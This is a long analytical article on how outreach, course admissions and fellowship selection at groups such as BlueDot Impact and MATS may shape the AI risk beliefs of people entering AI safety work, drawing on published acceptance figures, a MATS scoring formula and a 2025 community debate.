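# How recruitment and hiring filter the risk beliefs of people entering AI safety

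## How people enter AI safety work and where they can be filtered

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The few people who do this work are in AI companies, nonprofit research groups, universities and governments. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, who heads the training nonprofit BlueDot Impact, estimated that two to three thousand people work on it full-time. Counts vary with who qualifies as a safety worker, and *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range from 1,100 to a few thousand.

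People usually enter AI safety work by encountering the subject, joining a reading group or course, doing a fellowship and then getting a job. People in the field call this sequence the pipeline, and fewer people remain after each step. Some of the loss is due to *screening*, in which organisers, mentors and employers choose whom to admit. The rest is mostly *self-selection*, in which people decide for themselves whether to apply and whether to leave. Either process can change the mix of beliefs among those who remain. The relevant belief here is a person's *risk estimate*, often called p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If people in AI safety have a high average risk estimate, the cause could be what they learned on the way in, or that people with higher estimates were more likely to get through.

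### One student's route

Ruth, a hypothetical second-year computer science student, reads an article about AI risk. A week later, she sees a poster for a talk by a campus AI safety group.

Whether a student encounters an AI safety group depends on where she studies. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. They also cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. A student at one of the other 63 universities may never apply to anything in the field, even though she never made a choice about it. People who never apply therefore include both those who heard the case for AI safety and were unmoved and those who never heard it.

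A newcomer to a university AI safety group may hear little about extinction at first. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes one group whose organisers initially played down catastrophic risk and let the readings introduce it. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia that welcomed every kind of worry about AI, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons. The members who cared most about extinction were then outnumbered, and the rest kept asking for more on present-day harms. At least in some groups, people with many different views on AI risk take part at this first step.

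A reading group comes next. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes one that lasts eight weeks and requires no work between meetings. It starts with trends in AI capability, then covers how a system can end up pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and reaches threats such as power-seeking AI and bioterrorism about halfway through. The second half covers technical remedies, law and careers. A student who leaves in week three has missed a good part of the argument, though others might assume she rejected it.

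The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* allows a rough comparison of screening with dropping out in a student group's introductory technical programme. In the autumn, 150 people applied and the organisers accepted about 58. In the spring, 88 applied and they accepted 68. Technical groups ended at about half their starting size. If that was true in both terms, screening removed about 92 people in the autumn and dropping out about 29, while in the spring screening removed 20 and dropping out about 34. The organisers attributed the difference in acceptance rates to the number of applications. Which filter removes more people can therefore change within a year simply because more or fewer people apply for a limited number of places.

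The same organisers report that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or who looks likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. This looks like self-selection, but they also advise organisers to spend their time on the most motivated members, which would produce some of the same pattern.

Ruth finishes and applies for a larger course, such as one of BlueDot Impact's. BlueDot Impact says it grew out of reading groups that a handful of people started in Cambridge in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and could not find where to begin. Its best-known early course was AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Today most students start with a course on AGI strategy, and each course takes 25 to 40 hours. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact described a community of more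 than 8,000 and said that it rejects more than half of applications to the strategy course. It directed people who had not yet thought seriously about the risks to a shorter course first. By November it was reporting more than 10,000 alumni, a quarter of whom find what it considers impactful roles within six months of finishing. The figure does not separate the other three-quarters, who include people who tried and failed, people still at university and people who lost interest.

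People who miss an early step can lose the chance to take a later one. ML4Good (2026), which runs short residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events with a campus group. The order is not rigid, though. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a fellowship that does not require prior experience in AI safety.

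MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is among the field's best-known fellowships. It pairs each fellow with a working researcher for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, covers housing and travel, and pays a stipend. In January 2026, MATS (2026) reported that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. It has since moved to three cohorts a year, and its summer 2026 cohort, the largest until then, had room for about 120 fellows. Among AI companies, Anthropic runs a Fellows programme, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship in April.

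Ruth may decide not to apply because she thinks she isn't good enough, can't spend a summer abroad, or doubts that AI is as dangerous as the course claimed. Only the last reason concerns her risk estimate, and nobody at MATS will know which one stopped her. If she does apply, her chances are poor. MATS's unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, lists 2,203 applications, 804 that reached the mentors and 126 offers.

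Few MATS fellows seem to leave by choice after the main programme, when they can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply for it. If the two figures describe similar cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply. At Georgia Tech, by comparison, half the technical students had left by the end of an introductory programme.

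The last step is getting a job, and many applicants will be rejected. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about as many as the whole field employs full-time by Erwan's count, so the field would have to nearly double in a year to hire them all. Some will do a second fellowship or return to a degree, and some will give up and take other work, though MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The same review lists, as one benefit of a fellowship, that it helps people prove *mission alignment* to employers, meaning commitment to an organisation's purpose (effective altruists often say "value alignment"). Passing one filter helps a candidate pass the next, so later steps can amplify whatever the early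 ones select for.

### How effective altruism came to feed the field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, when hardly any university department or company offered a career in preventing AI catastrophe. The case for worrying about such a catastrophe circulated mainly among philosophers and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many effective altruists read the case and found it persuasive, since even a small chance of extinction matters greatly to someone who counts every life at stake. The movement had campus clubs, conferences, donors and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled entry *80,000 Hours*, the organisation has prioritised AI safety since 2016 and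 turned explicitly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025. So for some years, young people who took AI safety jobs had often started by asking how to do good and only later turned to AI.

Several of the people who built the pipeline came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA). Erwan was executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge before he co-founded BlueDot (Hear This Idea, *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, 2022). In BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, Ryan Kidd, one of the two executive directors of MATS, recounts how discovering EA during his physics doctorate redirected his career. The campus groups also have ties to EA. Lucy and Josh looked for fellow organisers at their university's EA club, among other places, and ran the group on money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA that is now called Coefficient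 Giving.

By 2026 AI safety had developed its own recruitment organisations. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy was handing its funding of AI safety student organisers to Kairos, a specialist body that began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Programmes also recruit well beyond effective altruism (EA). MATS (2026) asks for people with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity and nuclear policy. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot offers to supervise fellows on projects such as winning over maths olympiad winners or elite military units. BlueDot's *Startup studio* says the organisation aims for a workforce of 100,000 by 2030, which EA clubs could not supply. Ordinary computer science departments have also taken up the subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard,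 calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

The older connections remain. In late 2025, EA's opportunities board still advertised the *Pathfinder Fellowship*, listing more engagement with EA among the benefits. 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* gathers the details of people who want to reduce catastrophic AI risk and passes them to organisations that are hiring. Some outsiders still find the recruiting odd. Saphra compared the suspicion it arouses to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A student like Ruth can now reach a fellowship without attending an EA club, though there is a fair chance that someone who attended one will read her application.

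### What a filter might pick up

A step in the pipeline can favour people for quite different qualities, four of which matter here. The differences between them are clearest in applicants who have only one of the four.

Ability is skill at the work. A superb programmer, for example, might want the stipend and a line on his CV but think talk of AI catastrophe is silly, without having read any of it.

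Motivation is the drive to do the work and keep at it. A campaigner against biased hiring software might be motivated enough to give up her evenings to make AI less harmful, yet be unable to code, put the chance of extinction near zero and refuse to discuss it.

*Openness to the arguments* is willingness to hear the case for catastrophic risk and weigh it fairly, whatever one concludes. For example, a history student with average technical talent shows this openness by reading the whole syllabus and taking the objections as seriously as the case itself, even if the student settles on a risk estimate of 1% and returns to studying medieval trade with no wish to change career.

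The conclusion is a high estimate of AI risk. A person can adopt a 60% estimate from a podcast without being willing to consider counterarguments, having relevant skills or planning to act on it.

*Concern* is how seriously a person takes the risk and how much they want to act on it. It contributes to motivation and does not require a high estimate of the risk. Someone may think that even a 2% chance of everyone dying is reason enough to give up a comfortable job.

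Real applicants have all of these in some mixture, and selection procedures rarely isolate one. A coding test comes close, since it mostly measures ability. But Ruth's essay on why she wants to work in AI safety will show how well she writes, how keen she is, whether she has dealt with objections and, very likely, how dangerous she thinks AI is. A reader who means to reward careful reasoning may end up rewarding a particular estimate of AI risk. Dropping out is also hard to interpret, because a student who stops coming to a reading group in week four might be unconvinced or might have an exam.

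The difference affects how much weight an outsider should give to agreement inside the field. Suppose a survey finds that people working in AI safety typically put the risk at 20%, and that comparable people elsewhere put it at 2%. If the first group got in on skill and reached 20% by studying the problem, their estimate is some evidence about the risk. If they got in because they already believed something like 20%, the conclusion might still be true, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it, because the entry process would have produced much of that agreement whether or not the arguments were good.

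There are four competing views of what the filters do or should do. One is that programmes choose applicants for ability and drive, and that a candidate's risk estimate plays little part. A second is that programmes should choose people who already grasp the risk, because those who don't will drift into work that does nothing to reduce it. A third, more critical view is that the main filter comes earlier, in outreach and reading groups that doubters leave before the application stage. A fourth is that people mostly select themselves, much as academics lean left largely because left-leaning graduates are more likely to want to be academics.

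## The view that programmes choose applicants for ability and drive

MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme and BlueDot Impact all publish what they look for in applicants. Depending on the programme, the criteria include fluency in Python, some research to show or a career plan, but none of the three lists an estimate of AI risk.

Programmes have practical reasons to choose people this way. A MATS mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week over three months, usually hoping to get some research out of it. That mentor may get much more from a fellow who works quickly and puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% than from one who puts it at 50% but can't get an experiment to run. Anyone can state a high estimate, and a programme can't check it the way it can check whether code runs. When a programme takes one applicant in twenty, most of the people it turns away probably care about AI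 safety too, so caring about it can't be what got the others in.

If this view is right, people in AI safety formed their high risk estimates before they applied or after they got in, and selection does little to explain those estimates.

### What the programmes ask for

MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, every applicant had to write two answers of 200 to 600 words and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who passed this stage and wanted to do experimental work then took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste (roughly, judgement about which research is worth doing). The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants next chose among "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set work tests,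 and ranked the people they wanted. A matching process then combined their rankings with the applicants' own. MATS contacts referees only if a candidate gets far enough, and asks them to fill in a form instead of writing a letter, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

More detail exists for the summer 2026 cohort, in the unsigned analysis of that round. It sits outside MATS's own website and MATS may never have meant to publish it, so its figures call for some caution. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula that decided which applicants for experimental work reached the mentors:

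composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. A language model graded the applications against a rubric for each part. The composite has no term for belief, or even motivation. MATS collected other information, including a score for how applicants prioritised AI risks, but its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* treats this information as an addition to the composite, not part of it.

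This skills score removed more people than anything else in the round. Of the 1,991 applicants who passed a first screen for minimum standards, 1,187 went no further, which MATS attributes to the score. Mentors then did not rank 615 of the remaining 804.

Anthropic, whose Fellows programme has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, tells applicants that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials. They don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. For the cohorts planned for May and July 2026, the absolute requirements were the right to work in the country, fluency in Python and four months of full-time availability. Anthropic separately listed motivation to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and a strong technical background among the things that may make someone a good fit. Applicants went through a reference check,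 technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic's announcements don't give an acceptance rate.

BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of the applications to its AGI strategy course, and its selection depends more on drive. It treats each application as a sample of how the applicant will behave in a discussion group of six to eight people. It has turned away people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who were already active in the field. It wants applicants who are going to events, building things, writing or applying for roles, and who have a plan more specific than "apply for fellowships", a phrase that appears in dozens of applications every round. For the technical course, skill also counts. BlueDot Impact reports that a reviewer who went through about 1,000 applications found that most rejected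 applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked technical readiness or shown too little commitment to making AI safer.

The table sorts these criteria by what each most clearly measures. Familiarity here means knowing the field and its arguments, whether or not the applicant accepts them.

| Programme | Ability | Motivation | Familiarity | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Reasoning, coding and research assessments; work tests; research record | "Clear mission alignment"; wish for a safety career | AI risk models and the field's broader goals | No risk estimate; a ranking of AI risks in summer 2026 |
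| Anthropic Fellows | Python; technical background, assessments and interviews; research discussion | Motivation to reduce catastrophic risk; wish to move into safety research | Helpful but not necessary | No risk estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI strategy | Clarity of the written application | Action already under way; readiness to act within six months | Some serious thought about the risks of advanced AI | No risk estimate; focus on frontier AI |

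References and interviews could count as tests of almost any quality, since a referee can praise an applicant's code and her commitment on the same form. Even so, MATS and Anthropic use far more tests of ability than of any other quality. This is good evidence for the view, at least as an account of what those two programmes intend.

### Where belief can still get in

A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible can't sincerely want to spend a career preventing one. MATS describes reducing catastrophic AI risks as its only goal and wants people committed to that work, "not just a general career in AI". Anthropic's wording means much the same. So the criteria for motivation do exclude some beliefs, but only the lowest estimates of the risk, because a person can be concerned about a catastrophe without thinking it likely.

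A programme that treats equally concerned applicants the same whether they put the risk at 2% or 60% sets a minimum risk estimate but does not favour high ones. This minimum still raises the average estimate slightly. If a fifth of otherwise qualified applicants put the risk at practically zero and the rest average 15%, excluding the first group raises the average from 12% to 15%, a much smaller gap than that between 2% and 20%. The minimum also does not seem very strict, since in 2025 people in the field argued over whether MATS had admitted fellows with little concern about catastrophe.

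The requirement of familiarity seems at first to exclude few doubters, if people can acquire that familiarity after they are admitted. MATS tells applicants that they should already know the main AI risk models but need no prior experience in AI safety, which is consistent if reading is enough to learn the models. In its summer 2025 call, MATS (2025) described an ideal applicant who knew the field as well as someone who had taken a standard introductory alignment course, but it also admitted people without that knowledge and expected them to take the course before the programme began. It said that it judged applications mainly on answers to mentors' questions and on earlier research.

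Familiarity is more of a problem when it takes years to build. The summer 2026 composite counted research skills in full if an applicant's experience directly matched the chosen streams, at 85% if it came from an adjacent area and at 60% if it was distant. A first-rate biologist could lose 40% of her research skills score, the largest part of her total. The discount makes sense if the aim is to find people who can start quickly. But some applicants have directly relevant experience because they found the case for AI risk convincing enough to start working on it, so the discount partly favours people who were already convinced.

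The summer 2026 form also came closer than any published criterion to measuring belief. Applicants put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. MATS intended this to help tell whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors later ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. At those rates, about 64 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked came from the top fifth and 17 from the bottom fifth.

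A fourfold difference is hard to dismiss, but a ranking of risks doesn't show how likely an applicant thinks each one is. Two applicants can both rank loss of control first when one gives it a 1% chance and the other 60%. A high score may also just mean that someone has read the syllabus, and people who have read it have often done relevant research too. One could check this by testing whether the score helps predict mentors' choices after controlling for the skills composite.

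MATS measures how well a score predicts mentors' choices by its AUC, which is how often a random applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a random applicant whom they didn't. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Among applicants for experimental work who had reached the mentors, MATS found that adding the risk-ranking score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.71, but the margin of error includes no improvement. Most of the fourfold difference may therefore come from skill and relevant experience.

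Mentors may still favour applicants who rank the risks as they do. MATS concludes that the risk-ranking score is predictive mostly at the stages before mentors see applicants, but its AUC on its own was 0.65 in the whole pool and 0.61 among those who had reached mentors. In the same analysis, MATS recommends keeping the question as an easy and effective screen. If MATS used the score to reject people, agreement about which risks matter most would itself become a selection criterion.

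Mentors have a good deal of freedom in choosing fellows. MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors and mentors select fellows, with MATS staff overseeing each stage. MATS (2026) found that mentors who study the internals of AI models put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling and overseeing AI favour software engineering and soft skills. Since mentors differ this much in the skills they look for, it would be surprising if they all ignored an applicant's views on risk.

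Programmes might select for something other than ability and drive without noticing. Mentors later rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and these ratings rise and fall closely together. MATS attributes 60–70% of the variation to a single factor, and its *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* concludes that predicting the combined rating is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four. The best researchers may really be the most committed, but MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spills over into the others. If that happens after weeks of working together, it could easily happen in a short interview, where an applicant who shares the mentor's worries might come across as a clearer thinker.

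BlueDot Impact's criteria also touch on belief through the subject of the course. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reports that 54% of rejected applicants for the June 2024 alignment course had described too vague a path to impact, meaning an account of how taking the course would lead them to do some good. Another 35% had misunderstood what the course was about. It gives figures of 37% and 32% for an earlier governance course. Some of the people who misunderstood the focus presumably wanted training in corporate compliance. Others may have known exactly what alignment meant and thought that biased algorithms were the bigger problem. BlueDot can fairly turn both groups away, but turning away the second leaves fewer sceptics on the course.

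A student who has thought hard about the risks and settled on 1% meets its demand for some serious thought beforehand. She may find the rest of the application harder, because she still has to explain what she will do within six months about a danger she considers remote. Older guidance from BlueDot Impact went further and said its courses were for people who already "recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies" and want to act.

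### How BlueDot's judgements of applicants held up

A programme that chooses for ability and drive has to recognise them on an application form. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared BlueDot's assessments of applicants to one alignment course with what those people did during the course. At the time, BlueDot based most of its decisions on answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for working professionals. Readers graded each application from "strong no" to "strong yes", and BlueDot usually accepted everyone who got a yes and some of those graded neutral.

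| Outcome on the course | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by a facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Jones thinks two effects cancelled out in the others, because the top-graded people were often keener but also busier, and some with senior jobs saw no need for a course project when they were already doing similar work. His explanation is plausible and draws on interviews with participants. It is also possible that facilitators (who lead the discussion groups) and application readers both liked people who expressed themselves well and sounded enthusiastic, and that this has little to do with finishing a project.

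Jones also sees some predictive power in the fact that applicants graded neutral made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". However, a "strong yes" grade was itself one of the ways to count as a strong participant, so a gap of that kind would appear even if the grades had no predictive value. When Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, he found people who were by then working in AI safety or seriously trying to, and thought BlueDot should probably have taken them.

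Acceptance rates by source are more directly relevant to belief. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course through LessWrong, 58% of those who came from 80,000 Hours and 14% of those who came from LinkedIn advertisements. Readers did not score the source, though they would have seen it if an applicant mentioned it in a main answer. Jones's explanation is that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and to have thought about their path to impact.

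"Sharing the framing" could well include believing that the risk is high, and LessWrong is a likely place to find people who believe that. But people also use the site to practise writing up small research projects, and the strong applications that Jones reviewed were all clearly written. Someone who follows a recommendation has also usually made more effort than someone who clicks on an advertisement. The advertisements may also have been bad. After BlueDot changed its approach, early figures for the next round suggested that LinkedIn was returning at least ten times as much per dollar as before.

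The later performance of these groups is some evidence that BlueDot chose applicants for ability and drive. Of the LessWrong readers it admitted, 30% submitted a high-quality project, about twice the usual rate. If BlueDot had lowered its standards for them because it liked their beliefs, they should have done worse than other participants. Nobody recruited through the LinkedIn advertisements submitted a high-quality project, and a third of that group dropped out, but BlueDot admitted too few of them for these figures to mean much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BlueDot also graded the projects and required direct relevance to AI safety.

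BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who came from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that has made videos about AI risk. That was almost as low as the rate for applicants from LinkedIn. If exposure to the case for AI risk were enough to get people in, the channel's viewers should have been accepted much more often. Those who were accepted had the best attendance of any group.

BlueDot has since replaced the application form described above. When Jones reread the applications of strong participants whom his team had graded neutral, he thought the main problem was that they had been vague about their path to impact. By 2026 BlueDot was asking for signs that applicants were already doing something, which makes drive easier to see, but applicants who are still deciding whether the risk is real have less to show.

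### Scores at Yale and the people nobody observed

Yale's effective altruism group tested its own selection more formally. Its introductory fellowship was on effective altruism, with AI at most one subject among several, but the criteria are interesting because they explicitly included openness. According to the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*, four organisers filled 16 places from 80 applications. They rated applicants on altruism, drive to do as much good as possible, enthusiasm and open-mindedness. To show open-mindedness, applicants described something they had recently changed their minds about and argued both sides of one of their own beliefs. A separate rating for "potential receptiveness" covered whether they might apply the movement's ideas to their careers or donations. Newcomers scored higher than people who already knew the material.

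The organisers later checked whether these ratings had predicted who stayed involved. For four cohorts, they ranked the fellows by interview score and again by engagement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out of the fellowship and disappearing. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Cohort | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
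|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Having found nothing, the organisers withdrew their advice that other groups should be selective, and planned to admit everyone above a basic standard.

Several readers objected that the comparison left out everyone the group had rejected. Fellows had all scored well enough to get in, so their scores didn't vary much, which can make a real relationship hard to detect, a problem statisticians call range restriction. One reader pointed out that height is a poor predictor of who earns most among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to look for tall people.

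The organisers reasonably answered that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, so the fellows were close to the whole pool. They also couldn't usefully follow the rejected applicants, because the fellowship itself makes people more engaged. They knew of about three people who had become involved after a rejection, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. They conceded that the intervals were very wide but thought such a laborious process needed evidence to justify it.

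That seems like the right decision about how to spend volunteers' time, but it provides very little evidence about interviews. The organisers ranked at most 17 fellows in any cohort, and every interval includes a correlation of 0.5, which would make the scores well worth having. Even the spring pools contained only people who had applied, read an article and attended an interview.

The effect of range restriction is visible in MATS's summer 2026 figures. MATS reports that the skills composite predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among everyone who applied for experimental work, but only 0.68 among those who had reached the mentors. The composite was the same in both cases, but its AUC in the larger group also reflected how well it separated the top applicants from the bottom ones, many of whom no mentor ever saw.

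The same caution applies to BlueDot's comparison, which included no one whom its readers had firmly rejected, and to a result that MATS's analysts call a paradox. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three earlier cohorts that took the same commercial coding test. Applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to be admitted (AUC between 0.70 and 0.78), but among the fellows themselves, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analysts take this as a reason to rely less on the test. They may be right, but MATS has no ratings for the applicants who did badly on it and weren't admitted. The admission result is the relevant one for what MATS selects for, and it shows that the coding test, or something correlated with it, did matter.

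The rest of the application did not predict fellows' performance much better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the recorded features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. The features for the later two cohorts included a score for "AI safety motivation", so MATS reviewers were grading motivation before the 2026 composite left it out. Neither motivation nor any other feature was consistently a strong predictor.

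### What an application form can reveal about belief

If experienced readers struggle to predict from a form whether someone will finish a project, they are unlikely to do better at judging what that person privately thinks about extinction. They can see whether an applicant writes clearly, knows the arguments and has acted on them. But programmes publish advice on how to get in, so applicants know what selectors hope to hear. A sceptic who wants the stipend can read that MATS looks for mission alignment and write two good paragraphs expressing it, although MATS forbids applicants to use language models for this.

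Sincere answers don't reveal much about risk estimates either, since strong concern can go with a low one.

Honest doubters are the applicants most likely to lose out from this. Suppose Ruth writes that she has read the main arguments, finds two of them weak and wants to work out whether she is right. Her answer is about as good a sign of openness as an application form could contain. A reader looking for a specific plan and a commitment to act may still mark her down, while the sceptic with his two good paragraphs is accepted. Enough decisions like that would shift an intake towards people who are convinced or willing to sound convinced, even if every reader believed she was scoring drive.

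A finished project or a record of volunteering is harder to fake than a written answer, and it is evidence of belief as well as drive, because few people spend months of evenings on a problem they think is imaginary. References are also evidence of both. According to MATS, a referee from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with selection in the summer 2026 round. Applicants usually need to have spent time in the field to get such a referee, and people who doubt the risks may have left by then.

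MATS could find out how much applicants' beliefs about risk affect its choices by asking every applicant for a risk estimate and hiding the answers from everyone involved in selection. It could then compare the estimates of the people it accepted with those of similarly skilled people it turned down. Applicants who didn't trust that their answers would be hidden would probably give whatever number they thought MATS wanted.

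## The view that programmes should choose people who already grasp the risk

Some people in AI safety think MATS is making a mistake if it chooses fellows mainly for ability. They want a safety programme to look for people who understand why AI might cause a catastrophe and care about preventing one, even if those people are somewhat less technically skilled.

The disagreement became public in November 2025, when Ryan Kidd of MATS published *AI safety undervalues founders*, which called for the field to grow much faster. Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry that growth would dilute the field, since programmes like MATS could keep their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, doubted that they could. He argued that people who feel unfairly shut out start working against the selection process, and that the signs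 selectors rely on become less trustworthy. Kidd answered that MATS's standards had risen with every programme. Habryka thought the typical fellow had got worse, and said that by the end of a cohort half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

Simon Lermen, a fellow in 2023 and 2025, thought this was somewhat true. He proposed several changes to how MATS recruits, and a longer argument followed.

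### What Lermen and Habryka saw

In his second cohort, Lermen talked to fellows who were not particularly concerned about extinction or had apparently never thought about it. He also believed that most fellows were very concerned, though when asked how large a majority he meant, he said it was closer to 55% than 80%. He ran a poll and found that a significant minority had pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

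Lermen's account is milder than Habryka's. It also doesn't show much of a decline, because he remembered thoroughly convinced people as exceptions in both of his cohorts. Kidd said that the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience. He has met far more fellows than Lermen, but he was defending his own programme. None of the three reported asking a whole cohort to explain the risk.

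As evidence that MATS fellows had improved, Kidd cited a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, along with rises in coding scores, job placements and mentors' ratings. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons. He guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill.

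The ratings may not have risen. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS selection, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four main cohorts before summer 2026. The ratings cover knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment as well as research, so they are not evidence of a steady decline either. But the mentors changed over that period, and the new ones may have had different expectations.

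Another participant suggested that the early cohorts drew on a pool of people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom have now been through the programme. As cohorts grow, the share of such people falls, and it would fall even if MATS screened for concern exactly as before.

### The argument from motivation

Once the programme and any extension end, MATS has no say in what its fellows do. The skills it teaches are also useful for *capabilities* work, which makes AI systems more powerful and is among the best-paid and most prestigious work there is. Fellows who care about catastrophe have a reason to turn such jobs down, while those who don't will tend to follow the pay and prestige. A defender of Lermen's position concluded that selecting for motivation and cultivating it is by far the best way for an early-career programme to steer what its graduates do.

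One objection is that people who don't care about extinction may be motivated by curiosity or pride in their work rather than money. A defender of the view answered that building more powerful AI also satisfies those motives more easily than safety work does. That seems too strong, because some people find studying how a model works more interesting than training a bigger one. Still, general curiosity wouldn't keep someone in safety work, and economists who model motivated workers also assume a commitment to the particular mission.

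MATS had accepted much of this argument two years earlier. In May 2023 it published *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, which answered three worries about programmes that expand the field quickly.

One concern about the programmes was that they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs. MATS pointed out that three of its alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring, and it expected more employers and funders to appear. It counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment work there or gained skills for a later job in the field.

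Another worry was that the programmes supply people to capabilities research. MATS said that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It advertised mainly within AI safety and effective altruism circles. It also deliberately made the programme less attractive than an industry internship by paying less, requiring the knowledge taught in an introductory safety course, and using an application that required serious thought about AI safety.

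The last worry was that newcomers would defer to their mentors and weaken the field's thinking. MATS told fellows to learn their mentors' models of the problem without simply adopting them. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan naming the threat the project addressed and explaining how the work would help.

In a discussion of the statement, MATS said that admitting people who weren't motivated to reduce extinction risk was bad, because it might speed up their capabilities careers and take places from people who were. It expected that it could be less choosy once the field had grown. MATS's position in 2023 was therefore closer to Lermen's than to Kidd's in 2025.

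MATS also estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. At the lower figure, a cohort would do net harm only if more than five in six of its fellows went into capabilities. A MATS representative later thought one safety researcher might offset about 100. If either estimate is right, a few fellows going into capabilities would make little difference to the programme's overall effect. But MATS justified its original figure partly by saying that most capabilities researchers do pointless things like image generation, and a former fellow at a leading AI company probably wouldn't be doing that.

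Few alumni seem to have gone into capabilities work in the early years. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) put the share at 1.4%. That was apparently one person, because two of the three people it lists in that category answered too late to be counted. One of the three had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another was working on startups meant to help AI safety, so the category is loosely defined. The MATS representative who gave the figure of 100 also said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. By that ratio, one in nine of the two groups combined works in capabilities, which is enough to take the critics' worry seriously.

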